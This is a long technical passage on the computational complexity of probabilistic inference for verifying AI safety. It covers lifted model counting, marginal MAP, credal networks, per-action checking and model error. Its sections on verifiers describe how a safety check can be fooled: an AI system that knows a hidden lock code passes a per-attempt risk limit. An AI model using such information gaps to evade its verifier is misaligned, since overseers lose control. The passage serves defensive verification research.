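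The steps above assume that every rule applies to all objects. Guy Van den Broeck, Wannes Meert and Adnan Darwiche showed in 2014 how to handle rules that contain "some", such as "every machine has some backup". Their method replaces the rule with a new property A, which must be true of every machine that has a backup. A has weight 1 when true and −1 when false, so a machine with a backup contributes a factor of 1. For a machine without one, A can be true or false and the two weights cancel, so any world in which a machine lacks a backup adds nothing to the total. Because of the negative weight, a verifier using this method should calculate with exact fractions and not rely on rounding up.

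The number of terms grows quickly with the number of cells. *Complexity of Weighted First-Order Model Counting in the Two-Variable Fragment* (Tóth and Kuželka, 2024) gives a running time at most proportional to *n*^(*p* + 1), where *p* is the number of cells that the sentence permits. For 100 objects, the sum in step 3 has 176,851 terms if there are four cells and about 4.3 trillion if there are ten. Five independent yes-or-no properties produce 32 cells, so the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, roughly as many as there are cases to enumerate for 100 separate yes-or-no variables. Some programs avoid part of this work, but no known method does so for every sentence. A world model that describes each patient by 20 symptoms would therefore gain little from this algorithm, even though the running time is polynomial in the number of patients.

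### Two variables and three

In 2011 Van den Broeck introduced domain-liftability, the standard notion of tractability for these models. A class of sentences is domain-liftable if, for each fixed sentence in it, WFOMC takes time polynomial in the number of objects. He proved that two-variable sentences in which every rule applies to all objects are domain-liftable, and the 2014 method extended the result to all two-variable sentences. In 2021 Ondřej Kuželka added counting quantifiers, which allow rules such as "every machine has exactly two backups". His result also covers limits on totals, such as "at most five machines are compromised". In the network example, that limit means keeping only the terms with *k* ≤ 5.

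This holds only if the sentence is fixed. *Solving Combinatorial Counting Problems with Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (Wang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the problem is #P-complete even with two variables if the sentence is part of the input. Domain-liftability therefore guarantees that a model will scale to more machines, but does not guarantee that it will scale to more rules.

Inference is hard for some sentences in three-variable logic. When the sentence and the weights are fixed, the only input is the number of objects, so complexity theorists use #P₁, a class for counting problems whose input is just a number. Beame and colleagues found a three-variable sentence that is #P₁-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class. Such an algorithm would also settle an exponential-time version of the P versus NP question in the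 way most experts think unlikely. Assuming that no such algorithm exists is somewhat stronger than assuming FP ≠ #P, so this result is slightly less secure than the hardness of inference in Bayesian networks. It also doesn't show that every three-variable sentence is hard.

Many natural rules need three variables, such as transitivity: if x is upstream of y and y is upstream of z, then x is upstream of z. Researchers have added some of these rules back as axioms, which are conditions on one relation that the algorithm handles separately. Tóth and colleagues list axioms that require a relation to form a tree, to connect all the objects, or to contain no loops, and two-variable logic remains domain-liftable with any one of them. An engineer can therefore state that faults never spread in a circle. The list has no axiom for relations that are merely transitive, such as "x can reach y through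 the network".

### Order and time

A linear order puts the objects in a single sequence, as time orders events. Tóth and colleagues proved that two-variable logic with one linear order is domain-liftable. Their algorithm adds the objects in order and keeps a running total for every possible set of cell sizes. Each new object comes after all the earlier ones, so its permitted relations to them depend only on how many are in each cell. If the model doesn't specify the order, the algorithm multiplies the result by *n*!, the number of possible orders.

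Many models of time also need to refer to the previous step. *Faster Lifting for Ordered Domains with Predecessor Relations* (Zou, Mai and colleagues, 2025) handles this by also recording the cell of the most recent object, or of the last *k* objects if the rules look back *k* steps. One example is a weather model in which each day's hidden state depends on the three days before. The same method covers a grid with *k* rows and any number of columns. Its running time grows exponentially with *k*, much like that of variable elimination on a grid.

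Kuang, Kůla and colleagues (2025) proved in *Weighted First Order Model Counting for Two-variable Logic with Axioms* that WFOMC is #P₁-hard with two linear orders over the same objects, and also with two relations without loops. The proof uses two orders to arrange the objects in a grid and fills the grid with tiles that fit together only if they record a valid computation, so counting the tilings also counts the computations. A model that ranks incidents by both time and severity could run into this problem. The paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for one linear order combined with the "next" relation of a second, which shows which object directly follows which but not whether one comes anywhere before another.

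These results suit a model of one machine over many hours, in which the hours are the objects. A model of many machines over many hours is harder, because a rule such as "if x is compromised at hour t and linked to y, then y is compromised an hour later" involves two machines and a time, so it needs at least three variables.

To model a few hours, engineers can define a separate property for each hour, such as "compromised at hour 2", and stay within two variables. If machines never recover, each machine has five possible histories after three hours of spread. Each history requires at least one cell, so the sum for 100 machines has at least 4.6 million terms. After ten hours, there are 12 histories and about 470 trillion terms. A recursion written specifically for this model would be much faster, because further spread depends only on how many machines are newly compromised and how many are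 still clean. The general algorithm doesn't use this shortcut automatically.

### Measured running times

Several recent papers compare new lifted algorithms with older ones and with general-purpose counters, which write out the rules for every object and then count solutions. *A Fast Model Counting Algorithm for Two-Variable Logic* (Sun, Klipfel and colleagues, 2026) studies rules with counting quantifiers, for which earlier methods were especially slow.

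| Task | New lifted algorithm | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Split a sequence into a beginning and an end (Tóth and colleagues) | Hundreds of objects | General-purpose counters failed before 15 objects |
| Ring of objects with extra random links (Zou and colleagues) | 500 objects in a few seconds | Earlier lifted algorithms could not reach a dozen |
| Ring in which links are randomly redirected (Tóth and colleagues) | 90 objects within three hours | All other methods stopped much earlier |
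| Networks in which every object has exactly five links (Sun and colleagues) | Substantially more than 44 objects | Two earlier lifted algorithms stopped at 35 and 44 |

On the ring with redirected links, the general-purpose counter GANAK was faster than two of the older lifted algorithms, even though its worst-case running time is exponential and theirs is polynomial. This is possible because a high-degree polynomial can be larger than an exponential at practical problem sizes.

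The degree of the polynomial can be high. For the networks with five links per object, the best proven limit on the running time was proportional to *n*⁴⁰ until Sun and colleagues found an algorithm that reduces it to *n*¹². Doubling the number of objects could multiply the running time by about a trillion under the old limit and by 4,096 under the new one. The algorithm also handles rules about remainders, such as "every machine has an even number of links", which nobody had previously shown to be domain-liftable.

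Engineers may not have to write the logic by hand. Wang and colleagues designed a language for describing counting problems using sets, sequences and groups, and a compiler that translates these descriptions into WFOMC. Their system solved 675 of 695 test problems within 100 seconds each. But most of the tests in these papers are mathematical exercises or artificial networks, so they show how the algorithms scale, not how well two-variable logic can describe real plants.

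### Observations about individual objects

A verifier usually has observations of particular machines in a network, and these observations can break the symmetry that lifted inference relies on.

Observations about single objects do little harm. Suppose inspectors have found *a* compromised machines and *b* clean ones, which leaves *u* = *n* − *a* − *b* unknown. If *j* of the unknown machines are compromised, the total is *k* = *a* + *j*, so the count becomes

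Σⱼ C(*u*, *j*) × 2^(*n*² − *k*(*n* − *k*)), with *j* running from 0 to *u*.

The machines now form three groups, and those within a group are still interchangeable. Van den Broeck and Jesse Davis proved in 2012 that exact inference in two-variable logic remains tractable with such observations, called unary evidence. Their proof was for one algorithm, and *Lifted Algorithms for Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Sampling* (2023) extended it to any lifted counting algorithm.

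An algorithm that adds objects one at a time can also give each machine its own probability of being compromised, because it uses that probability only when it adds that machine. It can therefore handle a noisy sensor on every machine and different failure rates for old and new machines.

Observations about pairs of objects, called binary evidence, are much more harmful to tractability. Van den Broeck and Davis proved that inference with them is #P-hard in general, even for two-variable sentences whose rules apply to all objects. In an example from Kůla and colleagues, the rule is that two linked machines have not both failed, and an observer supplies a complete map of the links. With four machines and links 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 1–4, seven of the 16 possible sets of failures obey the rule. Together, the rule and the map give a formula with one two-variable clause for each link. Since the map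 can be any network, the formula can be any formula of this type, and counting the solutions of such formulas is #P-complete.

This is awkward for safety, since engineers usually know how their machines are connected and would want the verifier to use that knowledge. If they leave it out, inference is fast, but the result is an average over all possible networks rather than a bound for their actual network.

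Two kinds of map keep inference tractable. Van den Broeck and Darwiche studied the first, maps with low Boolean rank, in 2013. A block links every machine in one group, such as a department, to every machine in another, and a map's Boolean rank is the smallest number of blocks that cover its links exactly. When the rank is low, the program can replace the map with labels on single machines, such as "in the accounts department", which are unary evidence. Kůla and colleagues report that Van den Broeck and Darwiche expected real maps to have a large Boolean rank, which limits the method.

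Kůla and colleagues found the second kind, maps with low treewidth. Their algorithm combines the two main ideas for exact inference. It works through the map piece by piece, as variable elimination does, and tracks the exact cell of every machine in the current piece. For machines it has already processed, it records only how many are in each cell. Its running time is polynomial in the number of machines but exponential in the treewidth.

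The new algorithm is most useful when the map leaves some relations unknown. If the map specified every relation, ordinary variable elimination would often be enough. In one experiment, Kůla and colleagues divided people into groups of three known friends, any of whom might also have unknown friends outside the group. If friends of smokers also smoke, the possible sets of smokers depend on these unknown friendships too. Any two people might be friends, so the treewidth of the full model grows with the number of people, but the treewidth of the known friendships is only 2. The algorithm was much faster than three other programs, one of which compiles d-DNNF circuits.

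A partial survey of a network can have a higher treewidth than a full map of it. If the map is complete, every link that isn't on it is absent by default, and the algorithm handles all the absent links together. If engineers have checked only some pairs, each pair they found unlinked counts as a separate observation, just as a link does.

### When every fact has its own probability

Lifted inference also works poorly if every link has a different probability. Database researchers studied this problem separately. In a probabilistic database, each row of each table is present with its own probability, independently of the other rows. One table might list machines that may be compromised, and another possible links.

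Nilesh Dalvi and Dan Suciu studied a large class of queries, which ask whether objects exist that match at least one of several patterns. They proved that, for each fixed query in the class, computing its probability either takes time polynomial in the size of the database or is #P-hard.

One of the easy queries is whether some compromised machine has a link to any machine. Let *cₓ* be the probability that machine x is compromised and *lₓᵧ* the probability that it has a link to y. The answer is

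1 − Πₓ [1 − *cₓ* (1 − Πᵧ (1 − *lₓᵧ*))],

where Π stands for a product over all machines. The formula works because the events for different values of x involve different rows and are therefore independent.

Now suppose a third table lists machines that may be vital, and the query is whether some compromised machine has a link to a vital one. Computing the exact probability of this is #P-hard. Grouping the rows by x no longer makes the groups independent, because two compromised machines may have links to the same vital machine. Grouping by y fails too, because one compromised machine may have links to two vital machines.

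Dalvi and Suciu found a simple test for queries with a single pattern that uses each table at most once. Such a query is easy if, for every two variables, the sets of tables in which they appear have no table in common or one set contains the other. In the first query, x appears in the tables of compromised machines and links, and y appears only in the table of links, so the first set contains the second. In the hard query, y also appears in the table of vital machines, so the sets overlap but neither contains the other. Engineers can apply this test to a specification before they build anything.

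The hard query becomes easy if all machines have the same probabilities. Let *c*, *v* and *l* be the probabilities that a machine is compromised, that it is vital, and that a given link exists. If *k* machines are compromised and *m* are vital, no harmful link exists with probability (1 − *l*)^(*km*). The probability that no compromised machine has a link to a vital one is therefore

Σₖ Σₘ C(*n*, *k*) *c*ᵏ (1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × C(*n*, *m*) *v*ᵐ (1 − *v*)ⁿ⁻ᵐ × (1 − *l*)^(*km*),

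which has only (*n* + 1)² terms.

A verifier can use this sum even if the probabilities differ. Making any row more likely can only make a harmful link more likely, so replacing every probability with the largest of its kind gives a sound upper bound on the marginal probability of harm. The bound may be far too high if one link has a probability of 0.5 and all the others 0.001. Engineers can tighten it by sorting the machines into a few groups and using the largest link probability for each pair of groups. The group labels are unary evidence, so inference stays tractable if there are few groups.

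## Safety questions that are harder than a single probability

Circuits and lifted inference can compute P(harm) quickly once engineers have specified what the AI system does, what an attacker does, and how often each part fails. A verifier usually can't specify all of this in advance, so it has to find the largest probability of harm over many possible attacks, plans or failure rates. Finding that maximum can be hard even if each probability takes only a millisecond to compute.

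### Worst-case choices

A hypothetical plant has 20 pairs of pumps, and each morning a separate coin flip for each pair decides which of its pumps is on duty. An attacker disables one pump in every pair, and harm occurs if this stops all 20 duty pumps. If the attacker has to act before the flips, every attack succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. An attacker who acts after seeing the results can always succeed.

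Let *a* be the attack and *x* the outcome of the coin flips, and let h(*a*, *x*) be 1 if they lead to harm and 0 if not. Then

maxₐ Σₓ P(*x*) h(*a*, *x*) ≤ Σₓ P(*x*) maxₐ h(*a*, *x*).

The left side is the risk if the attacker acts first, and the right side is the risk if the attacker sees the coin flips. A program that swaps the maximum and the sum therefore still gets a sound upper bound, but here the bound is about a million times too high.

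Computing the left side requires a marginal MAP (maximum a posteriori) query, which sums out some variables and then maximises over the others. Finding the most probable explanation is easier because it maximises over every unobserved variable, leaving none to sum out.

Park and Darwiche (2011) proved in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* that marginal MAP in Bayesian networks is complete for the class NP^PP. PP contains questions such as whether most cases satisfy a formula, and asking whether a probability exceeds a limit is about as hard. A question is in NP^PP if a computer that could answer any PP question in one step could quickly check a proposed solution. So someone who could compute any probability instantly would still face a search over exponentially many attacks. The result holds even if every variable has two values and every probability in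 the network is close to one half.

Finding the attack most likely to cause harm can be hard even in networks where the probability of harm from any given attack is easy to compute. Take the formula used earlier, (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z). An attacker sets x, y and z, then the plant picks one of the three clauses at random, and harm occurs if that clause is true. Setting all three variables to true gives a probability of harm of 2/3, because the last clause is false. Setting only y to true makes harm certain. For any formula, the worst-case probability is 1 if and only if the formula has a solution, so computing that probability is at least as hard as deciding satisfiability.

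Park and Darwiche built a network for this problem that is a polytree, meaning that at most one path joins any two variables. Computing P(harm) for a given attack takes linear time in such a network, but marginal MAP is still NP-complete. They also proved that approximating marginal MAP on polytrees is NP-hard, even within a factor that grows almost exponentially with the size of the problem.

Variable elimination must sum out all the chance variables before it maximises over any choices, which can leave a huge table over the choices. Park and Darwiche measured this effect on 100 random networks of 100 variables each. When the variables could be eliminated in any order, the widths they found ranged from 11 to 18. When 25 of the variables were choices, which had to be eliminated last, the widths ranged from 22 to 34. At width 34, the largest table has about 34 billion entries.

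If there are few choices, the verifier can try them all. Twenty yes-or-no choices require about a million queries, which take about 17 minutes at a millisecond each, but forty choices would take about 35 years.

### Circuits for worst-case choices

*Solving Marginal MAP Exactly by Probabilistic Circuit Transformations* (Choi, Friedman and Van den Broeck, 2021) notes that marginal MAP is NP-hard even when the model has been compiled into a circuit that allows fast marginals and most probable explanations. As with causal queries, summing out some variables can destroy determinism, and the program can then no longer replace sums with maxima.

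One remedy is a constrained vtree, which puts the choices above the chance variables in the circuit. The program can then sum over the chance variables first and maximise over the choices afterwards. *Efficient Knowledge Compilation Beyond Weighted Model Counting* (Kiesel, Totis and Kimmig, 2022) proves that this takes polynomial time in the size of the circuit. The same method finds the choices with the highest expected loss.

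But the circuit may be exponentially larger. For the pumps, an ordinary circuit handles one pair at a time and needs about 140 nodes. If all the choices must come first, the circuit needs a separate part for each of the 1,048,576 attacks, because each attack succeeds for a different outcome of the coin flips.

Kiesel and colleagues relaxed the constraint. If the choices determine the value of another variable, that variable can move to the upper part with them. For example, a warning light can move if it goes on exactly when the attacker cuts the power. Moving such variables can make the circuit exponentially smaller.

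The small circuit for the pumps has marginal determinism, the property Wang and Kwiatkowska used for causal queries, so it doesn't need a constrained vtree. In each pair, the attacker's choice alone determines which branch can be non-zero. The program can therefore replace each sum with a maximum, which is one half, and multiply the 20 maxima to get 2⁻²⁰.

This property holds only for a particular set of choice variables, so a circuit built for one type of attack may not work for another. Teso and Vergari point out in *Efficient and Reliable Probabilistic Interactive Learning with Structured Outputs* (2022) that a circuit can trivially satisfy the property for every set if all the variables are independent, but few useful world models are that simple.

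A verifier can still get an upper bound from other circuits in one pass, by taking the maximum at every sum that has the property and adding as usual at the rest. Choi and colleagues use such bounds to search for the exact answer. In their example, choices that use the circuit's left branch have a probability of at most 0.558, and those that use the right branch have at most 0.336. Once the program finds a choice with a probability above 0.336, it can delete the right branch. It keeps deleting branches this way until the best choice is easy to read from the remaining circuit. On real datasets, the method solved more problems than earlier exact solvers and ran faster, although its worst-case running time is still exponential.

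### Plans that react to events

An AI system usually makes a series of choices and sees some of the results of each before making the next. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk study how hard it is to find a plan that reaches a goal with more than a given probability. If the goal is harm, their results show how hard it is to rule out dangerous plans. These results apply to compact models, which describe how each action changes each variable.

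| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does a given sequence of actions exceed the risk limit? | PP-complete |
| Does any sequence of limited length exceed it? | NP^PP-complete |
| Does any plan that reacts to events exceed it within a polynomial number of steps? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does any such plan exceed it, with no limit on the number of steps? | EXP-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and EXP contains those it can solve in exponential time. EXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the last result doesn't depend on an unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP.

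The last two rows cover models in which the planner always knows the current state and the plan may be too large to write down. Littman and colleagues therefore concentrate on plans of limited size. But a verifier can't safely use the second row for a system that reacts to events. In the pump example, no fixed attack has more than a one-in-a-million chance of working, but a plan that first checks which pumps are on duty always works.

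Adding a second decision-maker makes the problem even harder. A designer might look for settings that keep the risk low even under the worst attack, with random events resolved after both the designer and the attacker have chosen. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) places a maximin version of marginal MAP, which has this kind of structure, in a complexity class above NP^PP.

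### Probabilities known only as ranges

Guaranteed safe AI also requires the verifier to handle Knightian uncertainty, for instance about human behaviour. Suppose engineers know only that the tank's operator is absent with a probability *q* between 0.05 and 0.3. Then

P(harm) = 0.01 × (0.02 + 0.98*q*),

which lies between 0.00069 and 0.00314. Only the two endpoints matter because the formula is a straight line in *q*.

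After the alarm rings, the verifier again needs to check only the endpoints of *q*'s range. The conditional probability is a ratio of two linear functions of *q*, which either never rises or never falls as *q* increases, so its extremes are at the endpoints. It lies between about 0.0106 and 0.048. This whole range is above the limit of 0.01, so the verifier can stop the plant without knowing how often the operator is absent.

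A credal network is a Bayesian network with ranges in place of exact probabilities. P(harm) is linear in each probability when the others are fixed, so it reaches its maximum with every probability at one end of its range. With 50 ranges, there are about 10¹⁵ such combinations. In a fault tree where extra failures can only add harm, the worst combination has every failure probability at its upper end. In other models, the worst value of one probability may depend on the others.

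We can adapt a small example from *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013). Two sensors each read "high" with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and harm occurs if they disagree. If these probabilities are *a* and *b*, the risk is *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. It is 0.48 when both probabilities are at the same end of the range and 0.52 when they are at opposite ends. Raising *a* increases the risk only if *b* is below one half. With many interacting ranges, the verifier may have to search through combinations of their endpoints to find the highest risk.

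This search is closely related to marginal MAP, because we can add a variable for each range that chooses the lower or upper end. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) proves that inference in credal networks is NP^PP-complete. The problem can be solved in polynomial time on polytrees of yes-or-no variables, but Mauá and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard even on trees if variables can take three values. They also cite a polynomial-time method that gets within any chosen relative error for networks with low treewidth and few values per variable. A verifier could scale up the method's answer by that error to get a sound upper bound.

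These results assume that each probability is fixed but unknown. Human behaviour may be less regular. If each sensor's probability can vary with the other's reading, within the range 0.4 to 0.6, the risk of disagreement can reach 0.6. Mauá and colleagues call this weaker assumption epistemic irrelevance. Under it, exact inference takes polynomial time on trees but is still NP^PP-hard in general networks. Allowing more possible behaviours can therefore make the calculation easier, but the resulting bound is higher.

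*Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2022) uses the same trade-off for circuits. The method compiles a credal network into a circuit in which the weights at every sum are probabilities from the original network. It then works from the inputs to the output, and at each sum it picks the weights within the allowed ranges that make the result largest. This takes one pass if the choice at each sum is easy, as it is for simple ranges.

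The result is a sound upper bound, though it may be too high, because one unknown probability can appear at several sums and get a different value at each. In their example, at most 10% of patients have a severe strain of a disease. Half of those patients test positive, and somewhere between 40% and 80% have symptoms. A rule gives treatment if the test and the symptoms agree. Let *v* be the unknown fraction with symptoms. The probability that a patient has the severe strain and goes untreated is at most

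0.1 × (0.5*v* + 0.5(1 − *v*)) = 0.05,

whatever *v* is. The circuit uses *v* = 0.8 for patients with a negative test and *v* = 0.4 for those with a positive test, which gives 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.07.

Wijk and colleagues proved that this bound is exact for a different model, in which each unknown probability may depend on all the variables earlier in the circuit's order. If engineers think symptoms or human behaviour really might vary this way, 0.07 is the right answer.

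They tested the method on 960 queries about small and medium-sized networks. An exact algorithm solved 768 of them, and on those the new upper bound was too high by 0.0018 on average. After compilation, computing the bound took about 2 milliseconds per query, while the exact algorithm took 626. The average error is small for common events, but it is larger than the tank's entire risk of 0.00118. The test measured additive error, so it doesn't show how tight the bounds would be for rare accidents.

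### Long periods

All these problems get larger when the model includes time. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. With *n* yes-or-no variables, the process has 2ⁿ states. Standard algorithms find the most dangerous policy in time polynomial in the number of states, but 20 variables produce about a million states. A full table of transitions for one action then has about a trillion entries. With 40 variables, the list of states alone has about a trillion entries.

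The verifier also can't observe every variable, and hidden variables become correlated over time. Suppose a power surge occurs each hour with probability 0.1, and a surge breaks each of two valves independently with probability 0.5. Nobody records whether there was a surge. After an hour, each valve is broken with probability 0.05, so treating the valves as independent gives a probability of 0.0025 that both are broken. The correct probability is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, ten times as high.

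A verifier therefore can't ignore correlations to keep its tables small. In this example, it could track the number of surges instead. But when many hidden causes affect overlapping groups of components, there may be no such short summary, and exact inference may need a table over every component, as it did for the line of 40.

Verifying short periods limits this growth. In one scheme that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, the AI system runs for a fixed time, then shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved another period. They add that some systems can't just shut down. A self-driving car in traffic, for instance, needs a trustworthy backup controller that can bring it to a safe stop.

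Short periods also reduce the effect of errors in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.0001, this bound is about 0.99 after 100 steps, but only about 0.36 after a week with one step per minute.

But a short check can miss delayed harm. An action may cause no accident within the next hour and still leave the plant in a state where one is unavoidable. The specification should also require every period to end in a state from which the backup controller can make the plant safe. Finding these states requires a long-term calculation, although engineers can do it in advance for one simple controller. Some proof methods, such as supermartingales, can bound long-term risk without listing every state.

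### A neural network inside the model

To compute the risk of a whole policy, the verifier has to average over everything the AI system might observe. If the policy is a neural network, that network becomes part of the calculation. Wijk and colleagues include the policy by adding a variable for the system's decision, whose value is a fixed function of the observations. With a decision rule added to a 70-variable medical network, compilation took 287 seconds and computing the upper bound took another 4. Two other methods ran out of memory on the same medical network even without the decision rule.

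Averaging can be hard even for logistic regression, which works like a neural network with a single unit. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total *t*, and outputs 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), a number between 0 and 1. The average of *t* is easy to compute, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. But Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues proved in 2021 that computing the average output is #P-hard, even for independent yes-or-no inputs.

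To see why, consider the numbers 3, 5 and 6. Three of their subsets add up to more than 8, namely {3, 6}, {5, 6} and {3, 5, 6}. Suppose three fair coin flips determine which numbers are included, and *t* is 10 × (sum − 8.5). The output is close to 1 if the sum is above 8 and close to 0 otherwise, so its average is almost exactly 3/8. Multiplying this average by 8, the number of possible subsets, and rounding gives the count. For *n* whole numbers, a multiplier of 2*n* + 4 in place of 10 always makes the rounding correct, and counting such subsets is #P-hard.

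For a single unit, the hard cases require very large weights. If every weight is a whole number between −127 and 127, a program can go through 1,000 independent inputs one at a time and track the probability of each possible total. This takes seconds, because there are at most about 254,000 totals. A layer of ten such units is much harder, because the program may have to track ten totals at once, and these could have about 10⁵⁴ combinations. Vergari and colleagues showed that sums of decision trees avoid this problem.

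A neural network does not cause this difficulty when its input is known. Teso and Vergari describe models in which a neural network takes an input and sets the weights of a probabilistic circuit. Running the network once produces an ordinary circuit that computes exact answers to queries in time proportional to its size.

### Checking one action at a time

A verifier can use the same shortcut by checking each action when the AI system proposes it. The verifier then has the observation and the action, so it only has to compute P(harm | observation, action). This calculation doesn't depend on how the network chose the action, and the verifier doesn't have to average over other observations or search through every possible policy. If the backup controller takes over after the action, the model doesn't have to predict the AI system's later choices either. Attackers' choices and some probabilities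 are still unknown, so the verifier may have to compute a worst case over them rather than a single probability.

Small risks also add up. At ten checks a second, a verifier approves up to 315 million actions a year. To guarantee a total risk of at most 0.01 a year by adding up the bounds for individual actions, it would have to keep the average bound below about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. An additive error of one in a billion would be far too large.

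Finally, the verifier needs all the relevant information that the AI system has. Suppose a dangerous valve has a lock with 1,000 possible codes, all equally likely given the verifier's information. The verifier calculates that entering any particular code opens the valve with probability 0.001, so every attempt passes a risk limit of 0.01. But an AI system that has obtained the code opens the valve on its first attempt. The inequality from the pump example applies here, because the verifier computed the risk of a choice made before seeing the outcome, while the system chose afterwards. If the verifier can't access all the system's information, it can use the higher side of the inequality, which assumes that the system has all the hidden information. That bound is sound, but for the lock it equals 1, so the verifier would have to block all attempts to enter a code.

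## How accurate tractable world models are in practice

A computed probability of harm can be wrong for two reasons. Inference error occurs when the calculation doesn't return the probability that the world model defines, and model error occurs when the world model differs from the world. Exact inference removes only inference error. Peharz, who has worked on exact inference for a decade, describes the remaining danger as "garbage in, garbage out".

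Model error can be large even if engineers have measured every component's failure rate correctly. Suppose corrosion damages the tank's sensor and valve together, so that the sensor is faulty in a quarter of the cases in which the valve is stuck. The overall failure rates are still 0.01 for the sensor and 0.02 for the valve. Both parts now fail together with probability 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, and the sensor fails without the valve with probability 0.005. The true probability of harm is 0.005 + 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0055. Exact inference in a model that assumes independent failures gives 0.00118, which is nearly five times too low.

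### How model error builds up

The (1 − ε)ⁿ bound from Dalrymple and colleagues shows how quickly error builds up in a model that is wrong with probability up to ε at each of *n* steps. For ε = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, the bound is about 0.37. A model that is right 99.9% of the time therefore supports only a weak guarantee over 1,000 steps, even if the proof is flawless. To raise the bound to 0.99, engineers would have to reduce ε to about 0.00001.

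The formula assumes that the error probability at each step is at most ε, even when the model has been right so far. Otherwise the guarantee can be weaker. Suppose the model makes exactly one error, at a random step, in each block of 1,000 steps. The error probability at each step is 0.001, but every block contains an error. Errors can also cluster, which makes error-free runs more likely. If the model is either wrong throughout, with probability 0.001, or right throughout, the probability of an error-free run is 0.999 however long the run is.

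We can make "wrong with probability at most ε" precise by using the total variation distance. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model's distribution over the next state is within a distance of ε from the true one. We can then pair the real process with the model's so that they diverge at each step with probability at most ε. If the model's probability of harm over *n* steps is δ, the real probability is at most

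δ + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With δ = 0.01, ε = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this bound is about 0.642. Replacing exact inference with a method that overstates δ by 10% would raise it to 0.643. Improving the model so that ε falls to 0.0001 would lower the bound to about 0.105, so in this example model accuracy affects the bound far more than exact inference does.

Engineers also need evidence for ε. If the model rules out some outcomes at each step, they can see when an observation contradicts it. After *N* independent steps without a contradiction, they can be 95% confident that the rate of contradictions is at most about 3/*N*. Showing that the rate is below 0.00001 takes about 300,000 steps, or seven months at one step per minute. Like a test drive without accidents, this evidence applies only while conditions stay the same. But it accumulates faster than evidence about rare accidents, because every step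 tests the model, even when nothing dangerous happens.

### Circuits and Transformers

When engineers compile a circuit from a model they wrote themselves, the only model error comes from their own assumptions. Training a circuit on data can add further error. Researchers usually measure a model's error by its loss on new data, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. The true distribution has the lowest possible average loss, and the amount by which a model's loss exceeds that minimum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

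Zhao and colleagues compared circuits with Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Some of their circuits were hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes at random from one word to the next and each state has its own fixed distribution over words.

A hidden Markov model predicts the next word with a weighted average of those fixed distributions, and an average can't be more certain about a word than the most certain of its components. Suppose there are two states:

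| Word | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| valve | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| pump | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| fan | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Every weighted average of the two columns gives "valve" a probability of 0.45. A Transformer instead adds scores for each word and converts the totals to probabilities with an exponential function, so adding scores multiplies probabilities. Multiplying the two columns and rescaling gives "valve" 0.69. The higher probability matters for language because the words so far often leave little doubt about the next one.

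To measure the effect, Zhao and colleagues gave a hidden Markov model the score-based output of a Transformer, and gave a Transformer the averaging output of a hidden Markov model. They tested these and the two original models on the last letters of English words, on the Penn Treebank (a standard collection of English text) and on part of Wikipedia. The score-based version of each model had the lower loss on all three. The modified hidden Markov model roughly matched a small Transformer on the Penn Treebank but did worse than the Transformer on the larger Wikipedia dataset. Part of its improvement may come from the new output layer roughly doubling its number of parameters. But the two Transformers were the same size, and the one with the averaging output still did worse.

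A verifier can't simply adopt this improvement, because the argument for computing marginals in one pass requires a model built only from weighted sums and products, and the modified model no longer is. It can still predict the next word quickly, but a query about an event many words ahead may again require a sum over every possible sequence of words in between.

Circuits with a vtree also combine variables in a fixed pattern, while a Transformer can choose which words to combine for each input. On the synthetic sequences described earlier, a Transformer had an average loss of 3.02 per symbol, compared with 3.15 for circuits with a suitable vtree and 6.29 for circuits with an unsuitable one. On average, the suitable circuits therefore gave the correct symbol about 12% less probability than the Transformer did, and the unsuitable ones gave it about 1/26 as much.

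Combining circuits with different vtrees helped on synthetic mixtures but not on the Penn Treebank, and on a collection of airline queries it reduced the loss only from 6.98 to 6.76. Zhao and colleagues also forced Transformers to use fixed patterns, which raised their loss on the Penn Treebank only from 3.82 to between 3.83 and 3.87. The fixed pattern may therefore explain less of the circuits' difficulty with real text than the synthetic results suggest.

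### Results on text and images

The main obstacle to larger hidden Markov models is the table of transition probabilities, which has *h*² entries for *h* hidden states. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, reduced the computation for each transition by arranging the states in a square grid. A transition first changes the row within a column and then the column within the new row, so any state can still lead to any other. This takes 2*h*^1.5 operations instead of *h*², which is 256 times fewer for 262,144 states.

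They used the method to train models with up to 524,288 hidden states on text, and a related type of circuit on images. The table compares their results with those of earlier circuits and the best neural models in their comparison. Lower values are better in every row.

| Benchmark | Earlier circuit | Monarch circuit | Neural model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text8, bits per character | 1.69 | 1.57 | at most 1.47 |
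| One Billion Word, perplexity | 320.78 | 190.34 | at most 40.24 |
| ImageNet32, bits per dimension | 5.08 | 4.62 | 3.72 |
| ImageNet64, bits per dimension | 5.05 | 4.33 | 3.40 |

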